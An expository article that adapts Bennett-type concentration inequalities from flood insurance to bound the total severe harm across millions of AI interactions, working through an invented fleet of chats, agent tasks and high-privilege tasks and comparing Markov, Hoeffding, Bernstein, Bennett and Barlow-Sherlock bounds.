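# Bounding the total of rare severe harms across millions of AI interactions with Bennett-type inequalities

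## The question: how much severe harm could a fleet of AI interactions do?

A Bennett-type inequality puts an upper limit on the probability that the sum of many uncertain quantities will far exceed its average, based on how much each quantity varies and how large it can get. Researchers have adapted one such inequality to flood insurance, where an insurer wants a cautious estimate of its losses across properties of very different value. The operator of a large AI system has a problem of the same form. The system handles millions of conversations and tasks, and nearly all are harmless, but a few do serious damage. Staff can carefully examine perhaps a few thousand. The operator wants to state an upper limit on the total harm, along with a probability that the limit is wrong.

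Rare failures matter because they have so many chances to happen. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten million interactions produce about 100 failures. Ten million is a modest number for a large deployment, since OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users by July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Tests before release are much smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions of queries a day in deployment. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing a 1-in-100,000 failure, even if the queries perfectly resemble real use.

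Some measured rates are much higher than that. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. In 0.076% of them, the assistant did something with severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality, such as confirming a delusion. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. This figure counts potential for harm, not injured people. Signs that a user's view of reality had actually become distorted appeared in 0.048% of conversations, which they think is probably an undercount.

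Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal many times and a harmful answer once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it randomly generated 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. This is a good reason to describe each interaction by a probability of failure rather than call the model safe or unsafe on a given request.

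### The terms

An *interaction* is one unit of use of the AI system, such as a conversation or an agent's task, and it carries one amount of harm (usually zero). The *fleet* is all the interactions of one deployed system over a stated period, and *total harm* is the sum of their harms. The choice of unit can greatly change a reported rate. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of users active in a given week but only 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference. These rates measure distress among users rather than failures by the model, but a failure rate is also hard to interpret unless the operator states its unit.

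The harm done by interaction i is a *random variable*, Xᵢ, meaning a quantity whose value depends on chance. The interaction's *harm cap*, bᵢ, is the largest harm it can cause. In the simplest case, the interaction fails with probability pᵢ, causing the full harm bᵢ, and otherwise causes no harm.

The *expected value* of a random variable is its average over many imagined repetitions, here pᵢ × bᵢ. It need not be a likely value. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day. In their formula, they conflate this with the probability of at least one harmful output in a day, which is about 63%. The other 37% of days would have none, and about a quarter of all days would have two or more.

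*Variance* measures how widely a random variable scatters around its expected value. It is the average squared distance between the possible values and the expected value, weighted by probability. For an interaction that does harm bᵢ with probability pᵢ and no harm otherwise, the variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)bᵢ², which for rare failures is almost exactly pᵢbᵢ². Because bᵢ is squared, one possible failure of size 100 contributes as much variance as 10,000 equally likely failures of size 1. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. It is in the original units and gives the typical distance from the expected value.

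Two interactions are *independent* if the outcome of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Expected values always add up, but variances are only guaranteed to add up if the interactions are independent, or at least uncorrelated. If a faulty model update makes thousands of interactions fail together, the true variance can be far above the sum of the individual variances.

A *concentration inequality* is a guaranteed upper limit on the probability that a sum of random quantities exceeds its expected value by a given amount. We can also fix the probability, at 1% for example, and solve for the amount, called the *excess*. The total then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its expected value by more than the excess. The calculation requires facts about the interactions, such as their variances and caps, but no other data.

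A *confidence limit* is based on data. The operator takes a sample of interactions and carefully examines each one to establish how much harm it did, which is called an *audit*. The operator then uses the results to compute an upper limit, by a procedure that is wrong at most a stated share of the time. With a 95% limit, at most 5% of the samples the operator might have drawn would give a limit below the true value. The percentage describes the procedure, and the operator can't tell from one sample alone whether its limit is too low.

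### Three targets

"How much harm does the system do?" can refer to three different quantities, which are easy to confuse because the same audits are relevant to all of them.

The question can be about the harm already done by a past set of interactions. Last month's total, for example, is fixed but unknown, and the only randomness is in which interactions the operator audits. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, describes this as the standard view in survey sampling. If the operator selects audits at random and the audits are accurate, a properly built bound on past harm holds no matter how the failures came about, even if one bad update caused them all.

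Another target is the system's expected harm rate, which is the average harm per interaction it would show if the same conditions were repeated endlessly. Last month's failures are then themselves random. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) formalizes this as two random draws, one that determines the outcomes of the whole population and a second that picks the sample from it.

An operator deciding whether to keep a system running probably cares most about the harm it will do in the next period. That harm is uncertain because the operator doesn't know the exact failure rate, and because future failures would vary randomly even if the rate were known. The forecast also assumes that next month's users, requests and model will resemble last month's, which no audit of the past can check. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes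 an attempt at a harder version of this forecast, for a model not yet released. Rates do not carry over precisely from one body of use to another. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compared rates of undesirable behaviour in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with rates in its own production traffic. The WildChat rates predicted the production rates surprisingly well, though still loosely, with 95% of predictions falling within a factor of about 11.

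A thought experiment shows how the three differ. Suppose that ten million chats took place last month, that each failure does one unit of harm, and that the operator audits every chat and finds 110 failures. Past harm is then known to be exactly 110 units. The underlying rate is still uncertain, because a system with an expected 100 or 120 failures a month could easily have produced 110. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the estimated rate is about 10 failures a month. The error in a forecast for next month has a standard deviation of about 15, even if nothing about the system or its users changes, because it combines uncertainty about the rate with chance variation in next month's failures.

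Statisticians have worked with both kinds of population for about a century. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) traces the finite kind to Neyman and Bowley in the 1920s. The infinite kind goes back to Fisher and to Student, who wrote in 1908 that the indefinitely large population "need not actually exist". The two have been confused again in AI testing. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, says in its summary, *New Report*, that evaluators often report a single figure without making clear which they mean. The uncertainty is larger for the wider universe because it includes the chance involved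 in which questions went into the benchmark, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider universe.

For an operator with few audits, the limit is almost equally wide whether it covers past harm or the underlying rate. Mozer gives the correction factor between the two variances as 1 − n/N for n audits out of N interactions, which is 0.9997 for 3,000 audits out of ten million. But the operator has to assume more to bound the rate. Random selection of audits is enough for a statement about the past, while a statement about the rate or about next month also depends on how failures arise and whether they are independent.

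### An invented fleet

The following fleet is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Its ten million interactions fall into three classes. Most are ordinary chats. In agent tasks, the AI system acts for the user over several steps, for example by editing files or sending messages. In high-privilege tasks, it has permission to do something drastic, such as changing a live database. Harm is measured in an arbitrary *harm unit*, equal to the most harm a chat can do. *Exposure* is the sum of the harm caps, which is the total harm if every interaction failed as badly as it could.

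| Class | Interactions | Harm cap | Failure probability | Expected failures | Expected harm | Variance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 9,900,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 9,900,000 |
| Agent tasks | 99,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 | 99 | 990 | 990,000 |
| High-privilege tasks | 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Whole fleet | 10,000,000 | | | about 109 | 199 | about 1,189 | 10,990,000 |

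This calculation is standard in insurance. *Chapter 7 Aggregate Loss Models*, from an open actuarial textbook, calls it the individual risk model, in which each of a fixed number of independent contracts produces either no claim or a loss. In the special case of term life insurance, the loss is always the same known sum. We can treat the fleet the same way by assuming that every failure does its full capped harm. This assumption is cautious because, at these failure probabilities, milder failures could only lower both the mean and the variance. Under this assumption, expected total harm is the sum of pᵢbᵢ, which is 199 units, and the variance is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)bᵢ², about 1,189, so the standard deviation is about 34 units.

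Agent tasks make up 1% of the interactions but half of the expected harm and 83% of the variance. High-privilege tasks add very little to the expected harm, but together they have about a 1% chance of producing a failure, which would add 100 units, about half of the fleet's expected harm. Exposure is a guaranteed upper limit on total harm, but it is about 55,000 times the expected harm, which is too large to be useful.

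### Two separate jobs

The first step is to bound total harm when the failure probabilities are known. An actuary who knew every detail of the fleet could compute the distribution of the total exactly or simulate it. The actuarial chapter warns against the common shortcut of approximating the total with a bell curve for small portfolios, because their losses are skewed. Rare failures can also skew the total for a large fleet, as the high-privilege tasks show. A concentration inequality gives a limit without requiring the full distribution, but that limit is somewhat higher. Markov's inequality, the crudest relevant tool, uses only the expected value and puts the fleet's total below 19,900 units with 99% probability. Bennett-type inequalities also use the variances and caps, and give a limit much closer to the expected total of 199.

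The second, harder job is to estimate the probabilities from audits. The table assumes that 1 chat in 100,000 fails, but no real operator knows this rate. If auditors checked 3,000 interactions picked at random from this fleet, they would find 0.03 failures on average, and about 97% of the time they would find none. Finding none is weak evidence of a low failure rate, because a fleet with ten times as many failures would pass the same audit about 72% of the time. The upper limit supported by the audits then replaces the unknown probabilities in the inequality. The two chances of error add, so if the limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, and the total exceeds its bound at most 2.5% of the time when the limit is right, the final figure is wrong at most 5% of the time.

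## From Bennett's inequality to a separate cap for every interaction

Several concentration inequalities can bound total harm when the failure probabilities are known. Hoeffding's, Bernstein's and Bennett's inequalities, and the later version for flood insurance, all start from the same few lines of algebra but differ in how much information they use about each interaction.

E[ ] stands for an expected value and P( ) for a probability. Yᵢ = Xᵢ − E[Xᵢ] is the harm of interaction i minus its expected value. Yᵢ has mean zero, has the same variance σᵢ² as Xᵢ, and never exceeds cᵢ = bᵢ − E[Xᵢ], where bᵢ is the harm cap. When failures are rare, cᵢ is almost equal to bᵢ. For a chat in the example fleet, cᵢ is 0.99999 and bᵢ is 1. S is the sum of all the Yᵢ, which is total harm minus expected total harm. V is the sum of the variances, and c* is the largest cᵢ. In the fleet, V is about 1,189 and c*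 is about 100. The excess at 99% confidence is the t at which an inequality's upper limit on P(S ≥ t) equals 1%. All logarithms are natural.

### Markov's inequality and where independence comes in

By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity Z is at least a is at most E[Z]/a, because a higher probability would by itself push the average above E[Z]. The inequality gave the limit of 19,900 units for the fleet's total harm.

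Markov's inequality gives better results when applied to a fast-growing function of the total. Squaring S gives Chebyshev's inequality, P(|S| ≥ t) ≤ V/t², and an excess of 345 units for the fleet, which is already usable. But the bound falls only as 1/t², so at 99.99% confidence the excess would be ten times larger.

The exponential function grows faster than any power. For any λ > 0, S reaches t exactly when e^(λS) reaches e^(λt), so Markov's inequality gives

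P(S ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λt) · E[e^(λS)].

This is the Chernoff bound, which the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses to derive both Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities. The user chooses λ, which controls how heavily the expectation weights extreme totals. A poor choice makes the limit looser, but Jebara (2018) stresses in *A refinement of Bennett's inequality with applications to portfolio optimization* that any positive λ gives a valid limit.

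Because S is a sum, e^(λS) is a product of the separate e^(λYᵢ). **If the interactions are independent**, the expected value of this product is the product of the expected values:

E[e^(λS)] = E[e^(λY₁)] × E[e^(λY₂)] × … × E[e^(λYₙ)].

The derivation uses independence only in this step. At λ = 0.0445, close to the best value for the fleet, two independent high-privilege tasks together add 0.0016 to the logarithm of E[e^(λS)]. If they always failed together, they would add 0.071, about 44 times as much. Inequalities for dependent items, such as conversations with the same user, need a different step here.

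### Bounding one factor

What remains is to limit each factor using only the interaction's variance and cap. The tool is the function

f₂(u) = (eᵘ − 1 − u)/u², with f₂(0) = ½.

It rises steadily with u, from ½ at 0 to 0.72 at 1 and 3.10 at 4. Rearranging its definition gives, for any possible value y of Yᵢ,

e^(λy) = 1 + λy + λ²y² f₂(λy).

Since y is at most cᵢ and f₂ is increasing, putting f₂(λcᵢ) in place of f₂(λy) can only make the right-hand side larger. Now take averages. The term λy drops out because Yᵢ averages zero, and y² averages σᵢ². This leaves

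E[e^(λYᵢ)] ≤ 1 + λ²σᵢ² f₂(λcᵢ) ≤ exp(λ²σᵢ² f₂(λcᵢ)),

where the last step uses the fact that 1 + x never exceeds eˣ. In logarithms,

log E[e^(λYᵢ)] ≤ λ²σᵢ² f₂(λcᵢ).

This argument needs an upper cap on Yᵢ but no lower limit. The flood-insurance version, from Barlow and Sherlock's *Fast return-level estimates for flood insurance via an improved Bennett inequality* (2023), reaches the same line by expanding the exponential into a power series and bounding it term by term, which also requires that Yᵢ never fall below −cᵢ. That holds whenever an interaction's expected harm is at most half its cap, so the extra requirement makes no difference for rare failures. Jebara instead compares the curvature of the two sides, which, like the argument above, needs only the upper cap.

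The bounds also hold with an upper limit on the variance in place of the true variance, because they increase with V, as *One-Bit Estimators via the Balanced Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (2026) notes in its statement of the Bennett and Bernstein inequalities. An operator who has to estimate failure probabilities from audits will depend on this substitution.

The factor bound is almost tight for all-or-nothing harm. Among all variables with a given mean, variance and cap, E[e^(λY)] is largest for one that takes two values, the cap and a value slightly below zero. An interaction that does either its full capped harm or none is such a variable. Replacing 1 + x with eˣ also loosens the bound very little when failures are rare. Jebara skips this step and gets a strictly tighter inequality, but for a high-privilege task at the λ above, x is about 0.0008, and the two expressions differ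 by a few parts in ten million.

Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms, so

log P(S ≥ t) ≤ λ² Σ σᵢ² f₂(λcᵢ) − λt.

We call the right-hand side the *full sum*. It has one term for each interaction, and the user can choose λ to minimize it.

### One cap for everything: Bennett's inequality

George Bennett published his inequality in 1962. It follows from the full sum by replacing every cᵢ with the largest, c*. This is safe because f₂ is increasing, and it makes the sum collapse:

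log P(S ≥ t) ≤ (V/c*²)(e^(λc*) − 1 − λc*) − λt.

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = log(1 + c*t/V)/c*. With that value,

P(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−(V/c*²) · h(c*t/V)), where h(u) = (1 + u)log(1 + u) − u.

For the fleet, V/c*² is 0.119. The probability bound falls to 1% when the exponent is −4.605, which requires h to be about 38.7. This happens at u = 18.27, so the excess is 18.27 × 1,189/100, or about 217 units. Adding the expected 199 units gives an upper limit of about 416 units on total harm.

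The same function h appears in the standard tail bound for a Poisson variable, which counts rare independent events. A Poisson count with mean μ exceeds μ + t with probability at most exp(−μh(t/μ)), a bound that *Mathematics of Data Science* sets as an exercise. Pinelis (2009), in *On the Bennett-Hoeffding inequality*, shows that the bound on E[e^(λS)] behind Bennett's inequality exactly equals the same expectation with S replaced by a Poisson count of mean V/c*², minus that mean, multiplied by c*. Bennett's bound is therefore computed as if all the fleet's variance came from failures of the largest size. The fleet has an expected 0.01 failures of size 100, while the Poisson count in the bound has a mean of 0.12.

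Most of that overstatement comes from the agent tasks, which account for most of the variance although their cap is only 10 units. At Bennett's best λ, about 0.0296, the full sum multiplies their variance by f₂(0.296) = 0.55, while Bennett's inequality multiplies it by f₂(2.96) = 1.75.

### What Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities leave out

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, has the opposite weakness. It uses each interaction's own range but not its variance. The proof draws a straight line over the exponential curve between the two ends of the range, and for harm between 0 and bᵢ it arrives at a factor of at most exp(λ²bᵢ²/8). Choosing the best λ then gives

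P(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/Σbᵢ²).

The factor exp(λ²bᵢ²/8) is exactly that of a normal variable with variance bᵢ²/4, the largest variance that harm between 0 and bᵢ can have. An interaction reaches that variance when it fails half the time. For a chat that fails once in 100,000 times, Hoeffding's inequality therefore uses a variance of 0.25 instead of the true 0.00001. The fleet's squared caps add up to 29.8 million, which puts the limit on harm above the expected total at about 8,280 units, some 42 times the expected harm. Making failures rarer doesn't lower this limit, because the formula doesn't include the failure probability p. *Mathematics of Data Science* illustrates this with variables that are zero except with a small probability p. Hoeffding's limit stays the same as p shrinks, even though the variables' sum should stay closer to zero.

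Bernstein's inequality goes back to the 1920s, although the simplest modern proof gets it by loosening Bennett's. It puts the smaller expression u²/(2 + 2u/3) in place of h(u), which gives

P(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2V + ⅔c*t)).

Like Bennett's, it leaves out the individual caps. What the user gains is a formula that can be solved for t directly. With L = log 100 ≈ 4.605 for 99% confidence,

t = c*L/3 + √((c*L/3)² + 2VL).

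*Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) explains that, for an average of n items, Bernstein's bound replaces the squared range in Hoeffding's bound with the variance and adds a second term that depends on the range. This helps when the variance is small compared with the range. In the fleet, though, the second term dominates. The excess is about 339 units, barely better than Chebyshev's 345, because at u = 18 the expression that Bernstein's bound uses in place of h is well below h (23.5 against 38.7). This substitution loosens Bennett's inequality very little when u is small, but a fleet with a few very high caps has a large u.

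### Keeping the caps apart

Flood insurers face both difficulties, because the properties they cover differ greatly in value and most have only a small chance of flooding. Barlow and Sherlock observe that neither Hoeffding's nor Bennett's inequality suits such a portfolio, because Hoeffding's doesn't account for the small chance of flooding and Bennett's doesn't account for the differences in value.

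One remedy is to keep the full sum and search for the best λ by computer. Jebara's inequality is of this type. It is a product over all the items, each with its own cap and variance, and a formula supplies a good λ, though not always the best one. The example fleet has only three kinds of interaction, so its full sum has three distinct terms and can be computed on a pocket calculator. In a real fleet, every interaction might have its own cap and failure probability, and each trial value of λ would then require a pass through ten million records. That is still manageable for a single limit. Barlow and Sherlock needed far more computation because they simulated the annual losses of 1,000 hypothetical years up to 1,000 times each, and they had to solve the inequality again with a new t for every simulated loss.

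Their shortcut rests on the shape of f₂. Its power series is ½ + u/6 + u²/24 + …, and all the coefficients are positive, so for positive u its slope keeps increasing. A curve of this kind (a convex one) lies below the straight line that joins any two of its points, at every place between them. Each λcᵢ lies somewhere between 0 and λc*. Drawing the line between those two ends therefore gives a valid upper limit:

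f₂(λcᵢ) ≤ ½ + (cᵢ/c*)(f₂(λc*) − ½).

Multiplying by σᵢ² and adding up over all interactions produces a new summary number,

K = Σ σᵢ² (cᵢ/c*).

This is the total variance with each interaction's share scaled down by the ratio of its cap to the largest cap. (Barlow and Sherlock divide their sums by n and work with averages. Totals are simpler here and give the same limits.) The inequality becomes

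log P(S ≥ t) ≤ ½λ²(V − K) + (K/c*²)(e^(λc*) − 1 − λc*) − λt.

The first term is what a normal variable with variance V − K would contribute, and the second is Bennett's expression with K in place of V. So the inequality treats only K of the variance as if it came from failures of the largest size, and the rest as if it came from a normal variable.

Pinelis describes an older bound of the same form, which he and Utev published in 1990. It divides the variance using third moments, the averages of the cubes of the positive Yᵢ. If the third moments are unknown, replacing each with its upper limit, σᵢ²cᵢ, turns the 1990 bound into this one. Pinelis also gives a refinement that uses individual caps directly, but it improves on the older bound only when some items have caps no larger than their standard deviations. A chat that fails once in 100,000 times has a cap about 316 times its standard deviation,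 so the refinement doesn't help when all chats are like this.

The straight line is a rough approximation in the middle of its range, and Barlow and Sherlock tighten it with one more summary:

K₁ = Σ σᵢ² (cᵢ/c*)(1 − cᵢ/c*).

It goes with another function, f₄(u) = (eᵘ − 1 − u − u²/2 − u³/6)/u⁴. Their Lemma 1, in totals, is

log E[e^(λS)] ≤ ½λ²V + λ²K(f₂(λc*) − ½) − λ⁴c*²K₁f₄(λc*).

Written this way, the lemma is hard to interpret. Collecting the terms differently gives an equal expression that is easier to follow:

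½λ²V + (λ³/6) Σσᵢ²cᵢ + λ⁴f₄(λc*) Σσᵢ²cᵢ².

The first two terms of f₂'s power series are now exact for every interaction, and the largest cap affects only the remainder. For an agent task at λ = 0.041, the correct value of f₂ is 0.576. Bennett's inequality uses 3.29, the straight line uses 0.78, and Lemma 1 uses 0.59.

This form also explains why four numbers can replace ten million terms. In the full sum, λ and cᵢ are multiplied inside an exponential, so changing λ changes each term differently. Lemma 1 replaces f₂(λcᵢ) with a quadratic in cᵢ whose coefficients are the same for all interactions. The sum then separates into three totals, of σᵢ², σᵢ²cᵢ and σᵢ²cᵢ². The operator needs only these totals and c*, and K and K₁ are the same totals in other units. Because the totals depend on neither λ nor t, one pass through the records is enough for every confidence level. The operator can also add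 the totals across servers or days, as long as it stores them rather than K and K₁, which change whenever a new interaction raises c*.

Every part of the rearranged expression increases with the variances and the caps, so overstating either is safe as long as the operator recomputes all the totals from the overstated figures. For example, the operator can use bᵢ in place of cᵢ, without subtracting the mean.

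### Three versions and the Lambert W function

Barlow and Sherlock's main result, Theorem 3, uses the lemma to give three bounds on log P(S ≥ t). They differ in the choice of λ and in whether they keep the K₁ term.

B₁ is the tightest of the three bounds. It subtracts λt from the right-hand side of Lemma 1 and minimises over λ, which has to be done numerically because there is no formula for the minimum. B₃ leaves out the K₁ term, so its minimum has an exact solution. B₂ puts the best λ for B₃ into the full expression with K₁. This is also a valid bound, since any positive λ gives one. B₂ always lies between B₁ and B₃ and needs no numerical search.

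To find the best λ for B₃, set the derivative to zero:

λ(V − K) + (K/c*)(e^(λc*) − 1) = t.

The unknown λ appears both on its own and inside an exponential, which ordinary algebra can't untangle. The Lambert W function exists for such equations. W(x) is the number w for which w·eʷ = x, and most mathematical software includes it. With R = (K + c*t)/(V − K), the solution is

λ* = (1/c*) · [R − W((K/(V − K)) · e^R)].

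At the fleet's 99% excess, R is about 16.3 and λ* is about 0.041. In other fleets V − K may be small, so R can be in the thousands, and e^R is then too large for a computer to store. Jebara gives a short iterative routine that finds W(eˣ) without calculating eˣ, by solving w + log w = x for w.

### The example fleet at 99% confidence

The three classes contribute to the summaries as follows.

| Class | Variance | Cap as a share of the largest | Contribution to K | Contribution to K₁ |
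|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 99 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent tasks | 990 | 0.1 | 99 | 89 |
| High-privilege tasks | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Whole fleet | 1,189 | | 200 | 90 |

K is only 17% of V, so we can improve a lot on Bennett's inequality. The next table gives each method's excess and the upper limit on total harm, which is the excess plus the expected 199 units.

| Method | Information used | Excess | Upper limit on total harm |
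|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | expected harm | 19,701 | 19,900 |
| Hoeffding | individual caps | 8,280 | 8,480 |
| Chebyshev | variances | 345 | 544 |
| Bernstein | variances, largest cap | 339 | 538 |
| Bennett | variances, largest cap | 217 | 416 |
| B₃ | V, K, largest cap | 160 | 359 |
| B₂ | V, K, K₁, largest cap | 152 | 351 |
| B₁ | V, K, K₁, largest cap | 150 | 349 |
| Full sum | every variance and cap | 149 | 348 |
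| Normal approximation (no guarantee) | variances | 80 | 279 |

Separate caps lower the limit from about 416 to about 349 units and reduce the excess by nearly a third. The advantage grows at higher confidence. At 99.9%, the excess is 291 units under Bennett's inequality and 200 under B₁, so the operator could state a limit of 399 units with at most a 0.1% chance that the total exceeds it. This is lower than the limit of about 416 units that Bennett's inequality gives at 99% confidence.

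More detailed summaries can add very little, because going from four numbers to the full sum saves only about one unit. Barlow and Sherlock show how to extend their series with further summaries K₂, K₃ and so on, which involve higher powers of the caps. They found quickly diminishing returns in four invented portfolios of 100,000 items each, where all three versions closed a substantial part of the gap between Bennett's inequality and the normal approximation. The average failure probability was 9% in three of the portfolios and 50% in the fourth, far above anything plausible for severe AI failures, so we can infer little from them about the size of the improvement for a fleet of chats and agent tasks.

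The normal approximation treats total harm as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 34.5 units and places the 99% point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, at 279 units. This limit is too low for this fleet. The fleet is simple enough to calculate the distribution of the total directly, which puts the true 99% point at about 293 units, 94 above the mean. Total harm exceeds 279 units with a probability of about 1.8%, nearly twice the stated 1%. Much of the error comes from the high-privilege tasks, because a bell curve doesn't account for a rare jump of 100 units. Barlow and Sherlock saw the same weakness with their flood losses, which are strongly skewed.

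The guaranteed limits are instead too high, with B₁ about 56 units above the true 99% point. Almost all of this gap comes from the first step, which applies Markov's inequality to an exponential, because the factor bound is nearly exact here and the four summaries account for only one unit. Pinelis explains why that step gives a loose limit even in the best case. For a normal variable, the exponential method gives the limit e^(−x²/2) on the probability of lying x or more standard deviations above the mean, but the true probability is smaller by a factor that grows in proportion to x. At 2.33 standard deviations, the true probability is 1% and the exponential limit is 6.7%. Even if the fleet's total were normal, the method would give an excess of 105 units instead of 80.

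Some newer inequalities recover part of this loss. Pinelis uses a wider class of functions than exponentials, including cubes cut off at zero, and compares S with the same mixture of a normal and a Poisson variable. The result is always at least as tight as the 1990 bound, though harder to compute. *Efficient Concentration with Gaussian Approximation* (Austern and Mackey, 2022) gives inequalities for averages of bounded variables that hold at any sample size and approach the width of the normal approximation as the sample grows. It is unclear how much they would help here because, although the fleet is large, only 0.01 high-privilege failures are expected, so the total is far from normal.

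### When separate caps stop helping

The ratio K/V is the average of cᵢ/c*, weighted by each interaction's variance. It can be used to judge in advance whether separate caps would improve the bound enough to justify the extra work. If all the caps are equal, or if nearly all the variance comes from the interactions with the highest caps, K is close to V. As K approaches V, the normal part of the inequality disappears, K₁ goes to zero, and all three versions reduce to Bennett's inequality.

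Suppose the fleet's high-privilege tasks failed once in 1,000 times instead of once in 100,000. They would then account for 90% of the variance, and K/V would rise from 0.17 to 0.91. Bennett's inequality would give an excess of 451 units and B₁ would give 443, an improvement of less than 2%. Bennett's description of this fleet would be close to correct because most of the variation would come from the largest failures.

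A single extreme cap causes a different problem. Adding one task to the original fleet that could do 1,000 units of harm, also with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, raises expected harm by 0.01 units and the variance by 10, and hardly moves the true 99% point. But c* is now 1,000. Bennett's excess rises from 217 to about 830 units, and that of B₁ from 150 to about 483. Separate caps make the increase smaller but don't eliminate it, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a failure of that size, even when it is very unlikely.

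The operator can avoid this by handling the task separately. Total harm exceeds a limit only if the extreme task fails or if the rest of the fleet exceeds the limit without it. The extreme task has a 0.001% chance of failing, which leaves 0.999% of the 1% allowance for the other ten million interactions, and the excess returns to about 150 units. The operator has to choose which tasks to set aside before knowing which ones failed. The method also works only when even one failure among those tasks is very unlikely. The 1,000 high-privilege tasks have a 0.995% chance of at least one failure, so setting them all aside would use nearly the whole allowance, and the limit on total harm would rise from 349 to about 373 units.

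## What flood insurers know, and what can cap the harm of an AI interaction

Every limit computed so far for the example fleet depends on assumed harm caps and failure probabilities. Flood insurers also assume such numbers, but they have contracts and flood models to support them. The operator of an AI system has much less support for these numbers, especially for the largest harm one interaction can do.

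### The flood study

Flood losses vary widely from year to year. More than 20,000 British homes and businesses flooded in the winter of 2015–16, and the insurance claims came to nearly £480 million, according to Barlow and Sherlock. An insurer therefore needs to estimate its loss in a very bad year as well as in an average one. One common measure is the *200-year loss*, the annual loss that the insurer has a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding in any year.

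Full simulation is the slow way to estimate the 200-year loss. A flood-event model supplies many hypothetical years, each with its own floods. For each year, a computer draws a random amount of damage for every insured item and adds up the results, then repeats the process to see how much the answer varies by chance. Barlow and Sherlock used a portfolio of about 100,000 risks, made up of about 1.8 million subrisks, and 1,000 simulated years. With that many years, the 200-year loss is roughly the fifth-largest annual loss.

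Their shortcut avoids this addition. For each year, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and finds the excess t at which the inequality's upper limit on the probability equals that number. The year's expected loss plus t is one simulated loss. Because the limit is never below the true probability, simulated losses are at least as likely as real ones to exceed any level, so the estimates err on the high side.

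The shortcut estimated the 200-year loss at £123 million, give or take £5.5 million. Full simulation had a narrower margin of £3.5 million but took far longer. On a large portfolio, it took about 7.5 hours, while the shortcut took 2.9 seconds after about 47 seconds of set-up. Even including set-up, the shortcut was more than 500 times faster. The *Annals of Applied Statistics* had accepted Barlow and Sherlock's study by 2025.

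This speed made it practical to rerun the calculation with deliberately wrong inputs. When the expected damage was 5% too high or too low across the portfolio, the 200-year loss moved by about 5%, or about £6 million, which is slightly more than the shortcut's whole margin of uncertainty. Unbiased errors, which are too high for some properties and too low for others, hardly mattered because they mostly cancel out. For example, if the damage estimates for 100,000 equally valuable properties were each wrong by 20% in a random direction, the total would typically be off by about 0.06%.

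### The same inputs for an AI fleet

The flood calculation needs four inputs: the sum insured for each property, its probability of flooding, the distribution of damage if it floods, and the flood-event model. The event model has to account for all the dependence between properties, because the study treats damage at different properties as independent once the year's floods are fixed. All four inputs come from outside the study and it includes no auditing, so it covers only the easier of the operator's two jobs, bounding the total when the probabilities are known.

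| Flood insurance | AI fleet | What the operator has |
|---|---|---|
| Sum insured | Harm cap | Enforced limits for some tasks, guesses for the rest |
| Probability of flooding | Failure probability | Tests and a few thousand audits |
| Distribution of damage after a flood | Distribution of harm after a failure | Very few recorded losses |
| Flood-event model | Model of shared causes, such as a faulty update | Very little so far |

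The flood study's sensitivity test is less reassuring for AI, because an operator's errors are likely to be biased. The operator can't estimate a separate failure probability for each of ten million interactions, so it estimates one for a whole class, and any error applies to every interaction in that class. If chats in the example fleet actually failed once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100,000, expected harm would be 1,090 units instead of 199, and the 99% limit under B₁ would be about 1,260 instead of 349. The estimate would be off by a factor of ten rather than 5%, and a few thousand random audits would probably miss the error.

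Information on the size of losses is also scarce. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a method for pricing insurance against mistakes by AI agents. No claim histories for such agents exist yet, so they calculate losses with written rules that combine what an agent did with assumptions about the customer's assets. Experts reviewed 300 of the resulting labels and accepted 295 unchanged, so the rules seem reasonable to experts, but nobody can yet check them against actual claims.

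The AI counterpart of the flood-event model is the least developed. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for an AI insurance industry, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) urge risk-modelling firms to start building catastrophe scenarios for AI. For now, insurers manage the risk of many simultaneous losses by excluding some causes from coverage and keeping policy limits low.

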